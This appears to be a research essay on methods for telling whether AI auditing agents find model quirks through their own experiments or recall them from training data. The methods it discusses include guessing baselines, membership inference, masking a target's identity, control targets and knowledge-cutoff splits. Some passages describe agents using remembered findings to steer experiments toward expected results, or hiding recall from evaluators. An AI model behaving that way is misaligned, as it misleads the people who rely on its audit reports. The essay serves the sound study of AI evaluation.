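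The team then tried another probe, giving each model a paper's title and asking for the authors' surnames, four times per paper. The results reflected general knowledge of who works on what, plus some luck. For one paper, three models named four of the five authors. Those four had also written a well-known paper on the same subject in February 2025, and the models missed the fifth, who had not worked on it. For two other papers, the only surnames the models got right were "Li" and "Wang", which are so common that a model could easily guess them by chance.

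The commenter thought it would be better to give the model a paper's title and authors and ask for as many details as it can remember. The evaluator would put the same question to a model known to predate the paper, to see how much a model can get right by guessing. When the commenter asked Fable about a paper of his on how models behave when they suspect a test, it remembered that his model organism adds type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment. This is an anecdote about one model and one paper, but an evaluator might use this kind of quirk as a test case, and nobody would be likely to guess it.

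Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, show what can happen without a guessing baseline, though their preprint covers older models and deserves little weight as a measurement. They searched the web for copies of 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam for language models, and counted 13.8% as contaminated based on their overlap with web pages. They then asked six models to fill in a missing word from each question, or the text of a missing wrong answer. On average, this flagged 72.5% of the questions.

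Reddy and Karmakar read the 72.5% figure as evidence of memorisation because a word picked at random would almost never be right. But language models are very good at filling gaps even in sentences they have never seen. Since all six models came out long after the exam, the experiment can't show how much of the figure comes from memory and how much from ordinary skill with language.

### An older model as the guessing baseline

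Suppose an evaluator asks the agent's underlying model about a target ten times, without tools, and it names the published quirk in 6 runs. For comparison, the evaluator asks the same question of an older model whose training ended before anyone had described the quirk, and that model names it in 2 runs.

The older model can't have recalled the finding, so its 2 correct answers must be guesses. If the newer model guesses equally well, guessing explains about 20% of its runs too. Write r for the share of runs in which it recalls the quirk, and assume that it guesses in the others:

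0.6 = r + (1 − r) × 0.2

This gives r = 0.5. The best estimate is that the newer model recalled the quirk in about half of its runs and guessed correctly in another tenth.

Ten runs leave this very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 31% to 83% for the newer model and about 6% to 51% for the older one. The gap could be anywhere from roughly −2 to 67 percentage points. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, two models with the same true rate would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17% of the time. The evaluator has reason to be suspicious of the case but hasn't shown that the newer model recalled anything.

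More runs narrow the interval for the gap. If one model named the quirk in 30 of 50 runs and the other in 10 of 50, the interval would be about 21 to 55 percentage points, and the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Each run is a short question and answer, so 50 runs per model would usually cost far less than one full investigation.

Choosing the older model is a problem that more runs don't solve. The model has to predate the first public report of the quirk, which for Gemma's distress means it must be older than the 2025 press reports about Gemini. But if it also predates the target's release, it can't draw on anything written about the target when it guesses.

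The older model will usually also be weaker, so it may guess less well. The 2 out of 10 would then underestimate the newer model's guessing rate, and the evaluator would mistake some of its correct guesses for recall. Using an older model of similar ability from the same developer reduces this problem. The evaluator can also test both models on quirks that became public after both models' cutoffs. If the newer model does better on those as well, it is the better guesser, and the evaluator should subtract that advantage.

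Invented memories need a separate check. An agent might cite a paper that doesn't exist and, by a lucky guess, describe a finding that matches the real one. To see how often the agent invents memories, the evaluator can mix in questions about made-up papers or quirks. If the agent confidently remembers these, its claim to remember a real one is weak evidence. Details that nobody could infer are stronger evidence, such as an exact output string or the layer and head numbers that Claude gave for the IOI circuit.

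### Knowledge that a direct question doesn't bring out

A probe can also miss knowledge that the agent has. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by testing 13 models on 2,150 ordinary facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source text up to the point where the answer appeared, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without that text, in different wordings and in both directions. Each model answered every question eight times.

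The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. But they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without a reasoning step, or 11% to 12% with one. The standard for recall was demanding, because a model had to answer correctly more than half the time on all four versions of the question.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. But without reasoning it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A quirk that appears in one forum post and one paper is probably more like a rare fact. Wikipedia is also a favourable case because developers are likely to prioritise it in training, so the rates for forum posts could be quite different.

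GPT-5 could also recall more of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and the models could pick out answers they had failed to produce.

This is a problem for closed-book probes, because an investigation provides many cues. An agent that recalls nothing when asked about Gemma may send a few messages, see the target apologise in despair, and only then connect this with something it has read. Its report would combine a real observation with a recalled explanation, even though the probe had found no sign of prior knowledge.

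An evaluator can do several things about this:

- Leave reasoning switched on if the agent will have it in the real test. In models built for reasoning, it made 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they had failed to recall accessible.
- Add a recognition question. List the real quirk with three invented ones of the same kind, shuffle them in each run, and ask which one researchers have reported for this model. Pure chance gives 25%, and the older model shows how far plausibility alone raises that.
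- Give the agent the opening of the published write-up, stopping just before the finding, and ask it to continue. This comes closest to the way Calderon and colleagues tested for stored facts, but the opening may also make the answer easier to guess, so this needs the older model too.
- Show the agent a short transcript of the quirk and ask what it has read about the behaviour. This is no longer a closed-book probe, because the transcript is evidence from the target. The evaluator should run it in a separate session and record it separately.

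A negative result makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has learned about a quirk, and the probe detects 70% of learned quirks with no false alarms. After a negative result, there is still a 23% chance that the agent has learned about it. The 50% and 70% are invented, though 70% is close to the recall rates above.

### Membership tests on closed models

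It would be more direct to check whether the write-up was in the agent's training data. Researchers call this membership inference. Most methods rely on the fact that a model tends to find a text more predictable if it saw that text in training. They take the probability that the model gave to each token and calculate the average log-likelihood:

LL(x) = (1/L) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x is a text of L tokens, and each term is the log of the probability that the model gave to one token given the tokens before it. A score above some threshold counts as a sign that the text was in the training data. Detection is hard even with these probabilities, as *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) acknowledges. Developers of closed models typically restrict access to the probabilities, which rules out the standard methods (*Membership Inference on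 LLMs in the Wild*, 2026).

In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) found a partial solution to this. At each point in a text, they ask the model for the next word many times and estimate the word's probability from how often the model gives the real word or one with a similar meaning. They repeat the process with other texts placed in front, some that the model probably saw in training and some that it probably didn't, and compare the results.

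They tested closed models on 240 short passages, half of which counted as training data. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen passages, the method identified 67.3% of the training passages for GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test would therefore miss nearly four out of five training passages for an agent running on Haiku.

The method also requires many queries. Niu and colleagues used ten samples per word for the closed models and three versions of the context, so a 500-word forum post would take about 15,000 queries. The method depends on good comparison texts too. In a trial on an open model, it did no better than chance when 6 of the 14 comparison texts were mislabelled, and an outsider can rarely be certain what a closed model's training data contained. Artificial comparison texts worked better than badly labelled ones, but not as well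 as correctly labelled real ones.

Even a perfect membership test would show only whether a particular text was in the training data. A model could have learned about Gemma's distress from a news story or a forum comment instead of the paper. It could also have trained on the paper but retained nothing it can use.

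## Hiding the model's identity and adding controls without the quirk

A closed-book probe can miss a memory that surfaces only during the investigation, so to catch it an evaluator has to change the investigation itself. The evaluator can hide which model the agent is studying, so that the name can't prompt a memory. The evaluator can also run the agent on a *control target*, a model presented in the same way as the target but known to lack the quirk, and see whether the agent reports the quirk anyway.

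### How to mask a target

To mask a target, the evaluator removes whatever names the model or describes it closely enough to identify it:

- *Neutral labels.* The agent sees "Model A" in its instructions, and file names, folder paths and logs use the same label.
- *Stripped configuration files.* Open-weight models come with files that record the architecture, the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the format of chat messages. The evaluator deletes whatever the agent doesn't need, along with the developer's description of the model.
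- *A proxy interface.* The agent sends its prompts to a small program run by the evaluator, which passes them to the target and returns only the text of the reply. The program drops the model's name, the token counts and the original error messages.

An agent can still work out which model it is studying, most easily by asking it. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) audited 96 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve models to customers. At one endpoint advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, the model called itself Gemma 4. The proxy can filter brand names out of the replies, but the gaps are a clue too. The target's answer may also be wrong. *STEMMA* (2026), which tests whether models describe their identity consistently, reports that some claim to come from another developer, usually a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An agent that accepts such a claim may recall findings about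 the wrong model.

Token counts are another clue to a model's identity, because different tokenizers split the same text differently. The mislabelled endpoint in Parikh's audit charged for Gemma 4's token count on every message. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a community investigation that used over 600 requests to identify an unnamed model and compared token counts on 44 strings. The investigators correctly placed the model in the GLM-5 generation, but configuration evidence was better at identifying the version. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out that models in the same family can have different tokenizers, and that relay services don't always pass the counts on. A proxy that withholds the counts prevents most identification by this method.

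Masking is much less effective when the agent can read the target's weights and activations, since the agent can then count the layers, for example. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) cites REEF, which compares two models' activations on the same inputs to determine whether one was derived from the other through fine-tuning or compression. Masking is therefore best suited to tests where the agent can only chat with the target.

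Even then, the target's writing style remains. Parikh built profiles of 94 models from their answers to 96 one-word questions, such as "Name a smell". A model that says "petrichor" when most others say "lavender" tends to give the same answer when asked again. Given 40 answers, Parikh's method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% by chance. Adding a system prompt with an invented persona lowered accuracy by only 9 to 16 percentage points.

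Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did something similar with longer texts from eight models, each from a different family. Their classifier identified the source of 81% of unedited responses, compared with 12.5% by chance. Accuracy fell to 67% after they removed the opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, and to 56% after a language model also paraphrased the text. Versions within a family were harder to separate. The classifier told Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B in 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But knowing the family may be enough for an agent to recall the quirk, since Gemma and Gemini share a reputation for despair.

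These classifiers had labelled samples from every candidate model. An agent usually has only its memory of how different models write, so the figures measure how much identifying information the text contains rather than how often an agent would recognise its target. Paraphrasing every reply would remove some of that information, but it would also damage any quirk that consists of particular wording.

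A famous quirk can be enough to identify the target. For example, an agent that has read about glitch tokens could recognise an old OpenAI model from the reply "distribute". An agent can also try a list of published quirks on any target, and hiding the model's identity does not prevent that.

After the agent submits its report, the evaluator can ask which model it thinks it examined, to check how well the mask worked. A correct answer doesn't prove that the agent relied on recall, because it may have found the quirk by experiment and worked out the model's name afterwards. The transcript may show whether the agent identified the model before or after it found the quirk.

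### What masking changed in other fields

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well an agent finds natural quirks with and without the model's name. Researchers in other fields have run similar comparisons with and without the names of genes, companies and physical systems.

In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude tables of 100 candidate genes for each of four cancers, with seven numerical features per gene, and asked it to choose the 20 best drug targets using only those features. One version of each table had the real gene names, and the other, given to Claude in a separate fresh session, had codes such as Gene_088. On average, 16% of the top 20 differed between the two versions. Both lists contained the same number of targets with approved drugs, so masking the names hadn't made Claude worse at finding those.

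Showing the gene names favoured famous genes. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first for colorectal cancer when named and fifth when masked as Gene_088. Claude justified ranking it first by citing existing drugs that act on KRAS, information that wasn't in the table. DPP8, a more obscure gene with strong features, ranked third for glioblastoma when masked and ninth when named. The named and masked lists differed most for glioblastoma, where the features distinguished least between genes. If the same is true of quirks, a model's name will influence an agent most when the agent's experiments give weak or ambiguous results.

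Cuccarese repeated the test on about 500 large companies, asking for the 20 best value investments. Over five runs, an average of 7 of the 20 picks changed when Claude could see the stock symbols. The gene test used only one run per cancer, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for an unknown part of the 16%. An evaluator who copies this design should also measure how much masked runs differ from one another. Masking the gene names also didn't fully hide which genes they were. About 42% of colorectal tumours in the data had a KRAS mutation, and a model that knows this figure can recognise the gene.

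Masking had a much larger effect in *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the discovery of equations that describe how a system changes over time. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B data from 63 known systems and let it propose equations for 100 rounds, showing it the best equation so far and its error each time. It recovered 17 of the 63 exactly when they told it what the systems and variables were, but only 2 when they used labels such as x₀ and x₁ instead.

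Abhyankar and colleagues read the drop as evidence that the model had been recalling equations. Recall is probably part of the explanation, but a scientist can also use a descriptive name to infer what kind of equation to expect, so masking prevents informed guesses too. The masked problems were still solvable, since their proposed method recovered the right form for 69% of a system's equations on average with masked labels. In that method, Qwen3-32B only suggests which mathematical operations to consider, a separate program fits the equations, and the system collects new data where the candidate equations disagree. An evaluator who masks a target also needs to check that the quirk can be found without the name, because otherwise a low masked score is little evidence about the agent.

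It also matters whether the mask removes only names or also useful information. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) show this distinction clearly in *DMCD*. Their method works out which variables in a dataset influence which others. GPT-5.2 drafts a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, and statistical tests then check the draft against the data. They scored the result with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found.

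When KaPatel and colleagues replaced the variable descriptions for a simulated chemical plant with the neutral names X₁, X₂ and so on, F1 fell from 0.21 to 0.07. The published graph uses the same neutral names, so the change should not have hurt a model that had memorised the graph in that form. For weather-station data and several sets of computer-monitoring data, they replaced the names and reworded the descriptions but kept their meaning. F1 for the weather data rose from 0.75 to 0.79 after masking, and the best score on the monitoring data was 0.88. F1 dropped noticeably only on the data from a messaging system, for example from 0.61 to 0.49.

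In a quirk test, an evaluator can likewise hide the name "Gemma-3-27B" and still tell the agent that the target is a chat model with about 27 billion parameters. But a real auditor would normally know the name too, and could use it to look up how the developer trained the model. Hiding the name may therefore understate how well the agent would do in practice. It is better to run the test with and without the name and report both scores.

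### Comparing two models side by side

Hiding the model's identity doesn't prevent informed guesses, since an agent can accuse a chatbot of flattery just as easily without knowing its name. To find out whether a report depends on the target's behaviour, the evaluator needs to test the agent on a second model that behaves differently.

*Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an informal research update from a Google DeepMind interpretability team, describes agents the team built to look for differences between two models. The agent knows the models only as Model A and Model B. It has ten turns, in which it can write prompts and request up to five responses at a time from each model. It sees the responses but not the models' reasoning. Its instructions are to assume the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report "no difference found" if its hypotheses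 don't hold up.

The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair, each time with a different starting prompt, such as a request for a haiku or a question about boiling an egg. The targets kept no memory of earlier messages, so this design would probably miss quirks that build up over a conversation, such as Gemma's distress.

Three pairs of real Gemini models yielded nearly 50 findings per pair, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the three most interesting. When asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about both men and women and varied their names. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added crisis helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only if the user mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an extra line break,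 even when told not to. The team says the findings held up in spot checks. This is not a full validation, but it suggests that agents can find natural quirks this way.

As a control, the team put the same model behind both labels, so any difference the agent reported between them was a false positive. Google DeepMind says that the false-positive rate was generally low and that further work could probably lower it.

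The team also tested the agent on planted differences. They gave one of the two models a hidden instruction that applied only under a certain condition, such as to reply in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. Identifying the behaviour was worth half the points, and identifying the condition was worth the other half. The agent was generally better at finding the behaviour.

One of these runs shows how a model's identity can leak despite neutral labels. The planted behaviour was using British spelling when a prompt contained spelling errors. The agent instead reported that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. Model B acknowledged the brand, while Model A called itself a large language model trained by Google. The report scored zero because it was unrelated to the planted behaviour. But the agent had asked about the right brand, and either answer was enough to reveal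 the developer.

For subtler changes, the team compared this agent with one that could see only a single model. The agent with two models scored higher on almost every combination of behaviour and condition. In one case, where the planted change was to indent Python code with two spaces instead of four, the agent with two models noticed it, while the agent with one model reported that the target called nearly all cats and dogs "Barnaby" and nearly all vampires and chefs "Elias".

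That report also scored zero, although it may well have been true. A side-by-side comparison would not have revealed this habit if both models had it, so the choice of the second model determines which quirks an agent can find. Side-by-side access also gives the agent help it may not have in a real audit. Showing the agent one target per run, without saying whether that target has the quirk, is a better way to measure how much its reports depend on evidence.

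### Choosing a control for a natural case

The simplest control is a sibling or later version of the target that lacks the quirk. For the "Elias Thorne" quirk, Gemini 2.5 Flash would work. It comes from the same developer as Gemini 3 Flash, so a masked agent can't easily use the brand to tell which has the quirk. But the two models also differ in other ways, which could affect what the agent investigates.

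Sometimes all of a model's close relatives share the quirk. In the study of Gemma's distress, all the models that almost never showed distress came from outside the Gemma and Gemini families. A control from another developer will have a different style and probably a different architecture. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes how to compare the internals of such models by learning a shared set of features, which could help an evaluator find their other differences.

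The evaluator must also confirm that the control lacks the quirk. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives a language model a description of a behaviour and one response from each of two models, and asks whether the behaviour applies more to Model A, Model B or neither. The same check would work here, provided the prompts bring out the quirk.

The target model with the quirk trained away is a closer match. No published test appears to have used such a control for an agent investigating a natural case, so there is no direct evidence on how well it works. The main worry is that the extra training changes other behaviour.

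In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes by comparing models before and after a modification. One language model read responses from both versions and proposed a difference. A second model then had to use this difference to tell which version had written new responses. Pope and colleagues kept only the proposals that worked in this blind test.

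They applied the method to a version of Llama 2 7B from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter. None of the 135 proposed differences passed on prompts about personality and values, but about 10 of 50 passed on prompts that asked the model to continue a factual text. The modified model's answers were slightly vaguer and less accurate. A Llama 3 8B model with ten facts changed often drifted into politics, with a preference for Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edits concerned those places.

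Side effects like these might distract the agent, so that it spends its turns on the vague answers and never tests for the quirk. Its lower reporting rate would then look like good judgment. Google DeepMind's team had this problem when it tested its agent on a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume the user is female. The agent noticed shorter answers and missing formatting but never noticed the assumption about gender.

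A commenter on that work suggested training a model on its own responses, written under an instruction to show the desired behaviour, so that its style changes less. An evaluator could remove a quirk the same way. It would also help to give another copy of the original target a similar amount of training that leaves the quirk in place, and to use that copy as the new target, so that both models show the general effects of extra training.

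Experimenters could also connect the agent to an unaffected model and tell the agent that this model is Gemma-3-27B. If the agent reports that the model becomes distressed when users reject its answers, the idea must have come from the name or from a guess. But the model may contradict the label. In a test described in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models that were given a false identity named their true family in all but 6 of 320 trials.

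An agent that notices the mismatch deserves credit, even though that run no longer measures recall. Wrong labels also occur outside tests. Four of the 96 endpoints in Parikh's audit didn't match their stated model, although only one was clearly a substitution.

A false label makes the agent's mistakes harder to interpret, because an agent that trusts the evaluator and repeats what is known about Gemma has made a reasonable inference from a false statement. The evaluator can avoid lying outright by warning the agent in every run, including those with true labels, that the name may be wrong. The warning probably makes agents more careful than in an ordinary audit, so the test may understate how much they normally rely on the name.

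### Subtracting the reports that would have come anyway

With a target and a control, the evaluator can calculate how much the agent's report depends on the quirk being there:

D = (share of runs that report the quirk when it is present) − (share of runs that report it when it is absent)

The agent needs the same instructions and budget in both conditions, and the grader shouldn't know which model a report is about.

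Suppose an agent reports the quirk in 18 of 20 runs on the target and in 12 of 20 on the control. D is then 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Without the control, the evaluator would have recorded a success rate of 90%. If the control is a fair match, about 12 of those 18 successes would have occurred even if the target lacked the quirk. The 95% confidence interval for D runs from about 0.03 to 0.53, so the estimate is rough.

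The 12 false reports could come from recall or from informed guesses. D can't separate the two, but neither depends on evidence from the target, so the evaluator has reason to subtract both. Publishing the rates for the target and the control along with D is still important. An agent that reports the quirk in 6 of 20 runs on the target and never on the control also has a D of 0.30. An auditor would use its reports very differently, because it misses the quirk in most runs but makes no false reports.

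Unlike the shuffled results in the IOI study, a control target gives the agent clear evidence against the answer it remembers. But an agent that remembers a quirk and then properly checks both models for it can still get a perfect D.

For this reason it makes sense to combine controls with masking. In these invented results, the top row repeats the example above, and the control in that row carries the target's name:

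| | Quirk present | Quirk absent | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name shown | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.30 |
| Name hidden | 9 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0.40 |

Showing the name doubles the number of correct reports, from 9 to 18, but also raises the number of false ones from 1 to 12. If the name made no difference, a gap as large as the one in false reports would appear less than once in a thousand tests. With 20 runs in each cell, the difference between 0.30 and 0.40 could easily be chance.

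## Comparing quirks published before and after the knowledge cutoff

Masking and control targets change what the agent sees during an investigation. An evaluator can also leave the investigation unchanged and compare the agent's results on quirks first described before and after its knowledge cutoff. An agent can't recall a quirk that nobody had described when its training data ended. If it does much better on the earlier quirks, recall may be the reason, but the later quirks may also have been harder to find. Most of the work is in getting the dates right and ruling out a difference in difficulty.

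### How to split the cases

1. *Find each quirk's first public date.* Search forums, code repositories, social media and the press as well as papers. Look for reports about closely related models too.
2. *Find the agent's cutoff.* Use the latest date that the developer or another credible source gives. If the agent runs on several models, use the latest cutoff among them.
3. *Leave a gap.* Drop quirks first described in the last few months before the cutoff, because people may have written little about them by the time the training data ended. On the other side, count a quirk as later only if its first public date falls after the agent's release.
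4. *Match the cases on difficulty.* Rate every case before running the agent, and keep the dates from the people who do the rating. For quirks, the rating could cover how rarely the behaviour appears, how many turns it takes to bring out, and how easily someone could guess it.
5. *Run all cases the same way and compare scores within each level of difficulty.* Switch off web access, since the write-ups of later quirks are online even if they aren't in the training data.

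The release date is a safer boundary than the stated cutoff because a model's training data can't include text written after its release, unless the developer later updates the model under the same name.

Few published quirks postdate an agent's knowledge cutoff, especially if the agent is new. *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. People had publicly described glitch tokens, Chinese political censorship and Gemma's distress well before then. The model came out in September 2026, so an evaluator testing it in October would have about four months of later quirks to choose from.

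### How cases end up in the wrong group

An evaluator can put a quirk in the wrong group by dating it from a paper when a forum thread or news story reported it earlier. For example, an evaluator who dates Gemma's distress by the March 2026 paper and overlooks the earlier reports about Gemini will wrongly count the quirk as new to an agent with a January 2026 cutoff.

Developers also keep training a model after the main training run, often on newer data. Cui (2026) points out in *InquiTree*, a benchmark built from neuroscience papers, that many developers disclose neither exact cutoffs nor what this later data contains. A model could therefore have been trained on a write-up published after its stated cutoff.

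Even published cutoffs for the same model can differ. Cui lists September 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) lists January 2025. One date may refer to knowledge that the developer considers reliable and the other to the newest data of any kind. A quirk first described in May 2025 would fall after the January cutoff but before the September one. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, so the release-date rule would keep that quirk out of the later group.

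All three problems put quirks that the agent may have read about into the later group. The opposite also happens, because a quirk described before the cutoff may never have made it into the training data. Both kinds of error shrink the measured gap. Suppose exposure to a write-up raises the agent's score by E points on average, a share k of the earlier quirks never reached the training data, and a share m of the later ones did. If the two groups are equally difficult, the expected gap is:

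measured gap = (1 − k − m) × E

With E = 20, k = 0.3 and m = 0.2, the evaluator would expect to measure a gap of only 10 points. A small gap is therefore weak evidence against recall. A closed-book probe can catch some of these errors.

Telling an agent to ignore whatever it learned after a certain date doesn't replace choosing quirks by publication date, because the instruction removes nothing from the agent's weights and the evaluator can't check whether the agent complied. The agent may follow the instruction in its report and still choose its first experiment because of something it has read. It may also stop mentioning what it remembers, which makes the transcript less informative. If an evaluator uses such an instruction, a closed-book probe can show whether the agent still names the quirk much more often than a similarly capable older model.

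Kim and colleagues' benchmark asks systems to find earlier papers that could have helped a research project. For the main results, they used only models whose knowledge cutoffs came before all the projects' papers, switched off web search, and restricted the searchable literature to work published before each project's paper. They therefore used GPT-4.1 and o3, which have cutoffs of June 2024, even though much stronger models existed.

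### Thirty published findings about language models

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has the published before-and-after split closest to a test on natural quirks. In this benchmark, agents try to rediscover findings from machine-learning papers, and all 30 core tasks concern the behaviour of language models. Most of the papers appeared at three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. Two of the researchers chose the papers from about 50 candidates, keeping those with public data and models, experiments that run within 24 hours on modest hardware, and specific findings in a figure or table.

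To create the tasks, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 Pro to break each paper into a tree that runs from the overall question, through narrower ones, to individual experiments. They picked an experiment behind one of the main figures or tables and gave the agent the question one level above it, along with the datasets and evaluation criteria. They withheld the experiment's design and conclusion.

One task comes from the paper *Lost in the Middle*. The agent must find how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long prompt. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with accuracy highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest in the middle.

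An agent looking for quirks in an unfamiliar model would not get such a specific question, and some of the questions nearly give away the answer. One is whether adding more persona text written by a language model systematically worsens simulations of a population. An agent could make an informed guess at the main finding by answering yes. The best agent on that task scored 88.6 out of 100, but without a closed-book score for the same question, it's hard to tell how much the experiments contributed to that score.

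For grading, GPT-5.2 splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's findings into single claims and matches them. *Precision* is the share of the agent's claims that the paper supports. The share of the paper's claims that the agent found is usually called recall, but *coverage* avoids confusion with recall from memory. The final score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

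An agent with 50% precision and 40% coverage gets an F1 of about 44 out of 100. Wang and colleagues compared the automatic grading with human judgements on a third of the reference cases and found good agreement (0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Wang and colleagues ran each agent three times per task. Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, did best with an average F1 of 46.7. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5, scored 41.9. OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026. The researchers didn't block the agents from finding the papers online, but they inspected the logs and saw no agent try to find them.

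Agents could fail even when the answer had already been published. In one 2024 paper, researchers tested a model for racial bias in medical predictions by removing all signs of race from patients' notes and then adding back one racial label at a time. The agents skipped the removal step, so other signs of the patients' race remained in the notes. Claude Code and the GPT-5 version of OpenHands scored zero on this task in all three runs.

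### What the split can detect

Wang and colleagues split the tasks by cutoff only for the two OpenHands agents, so the comparison doesn't cover Claude Code or Codex. They used cutoffs of 1 June 2024 for o4-mini and 30 September 2024 for GPT-5. They also rated each task from 1 to 3 on how many steps the study needs, how hard it is to rule out misleading explanations, and how complex the analysis is. Totals of 3–4 counted as easy, 5–6 as medium and 7–9 as hard.

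| Model in OpenHands | Difficulty | F1 before cutoff (tasks) | F1 after cutoff (tasks) | Before minus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 16.8 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | −1.7 |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | −9.4 |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) | 21.4 |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) | −8.4 |

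Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage on earlier tasks. They conclude that the data show no strong sign of contamination, but don't claim to have ruled it out. They are right to be cautious, because the groups are so small that even a large effect could go unnoticed.

Before adjusting for difficulty, the GPT-5 agent averaged about 44 on its 18 earlier tasks and 30 on its 12 later ones. Part of this gap comes from difficulty, since six of the earlier tasks were easy but only one of the later ones was. Weighting each difficulty level by its share of all 30 tasks reduces the gap from about 15 points to about 7. For o4-mini, the same adjustment reduces a gap of 2 points to roughly zero.

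The GPT-5 agent's scores have a standard deviation of 23 points, so the 95% margin on the difference between 18 and 12 tasks is approximately:

1.96 × 23 × √(1/18 + 1/12) ≈ 17 points

The unadjusted gap could therefore be anywhere from about −2 to 32 points. Adjusting for difficulty removes some of the spread, but the margin on the 7-point gap is still roughly 14 points. The data are consistent with the agent gaining anywhere from nothing to 20 points from exposure.

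Recalculating the 23-point spread from this agent's scores shows that it is the spread among the 30 task averages, although Wang and colleagues describe it in their main results as variation across runs. The spread among task averages is the right figure here because the calculation depends on how much the result could change with different tasks in each group. Scores also vary a lot between runs of the same task. On *Lost in the Middle*, the o4-mini agent averaged 57.0 with a standard deviation of 40.5 over three runs.

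Small changes to the set of tasks can also change the result considerably. When Wang and colleagues added ten tasks on computer vision and neural network training, the GPT-5 agent's gap on medium tasks fell from 21.4 points to 6.9. Their task counts are also slightly inconsistent, with 13 medium and 10 hard tasks in the cutoff table but 12 and 11 in the list of ratings.

They don't state whether they dated papers by preprint or by conference, which matters for some tasks. *From Loops to Oops*, on how models behave when uncertain, appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and was submitted to a 2025 conference. GPT-5's cutoff falls between the two.

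With the same spread and two equal groups, an evaluator would need about 41 cases per group to reduce the margin to 10 points, and about 160 per group to reduce it to 5. If each case is run once and scored as a success or a failure, and the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard deviation is 50 points. A 10-point margin would then require about 190 cases per group. Few evaluators will have that many natural quirks.

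### Whether running experiments prevents recall

Wang and colleagues also argue that their test limits recall even for findings published before the knowledge cutoff, because an agent that has seen the paper must still write working code, run it and draw conclusions from the actual output.

The results partly support this. Depending on the agent, 42% to 71% of the claims that graders marked wrong contradicted the published finding. An agent that was merely reciting the paper would rarely contradict its finding.

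But the score depends only on the final conclusion, not on whether it follows from the output. An agent can also build an experiment to confirm what it remembers. For example, an agent that knows about the U-shape might place the relevant document at the start, middle and end of the prompt and look for a dip. If accuracy is flat, it might suspect a mistake or add more documents until the dip appears. An agent with no memory of the paper might accept the flat result and report it. The first agent's experiment is real and its evidence may be good, but it used what it remembered to decide what to look for and when to stop.

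Wang and colleagues traced most errors to planning the research and forming conclusions, rather than to writing or running code. Remembering a paper would help most at those stages. Requiring experiments therefore makes it harder for an agent to score well by reciting findings, but doesn't prevent it from using what it remembers.

### Why related tests disagree

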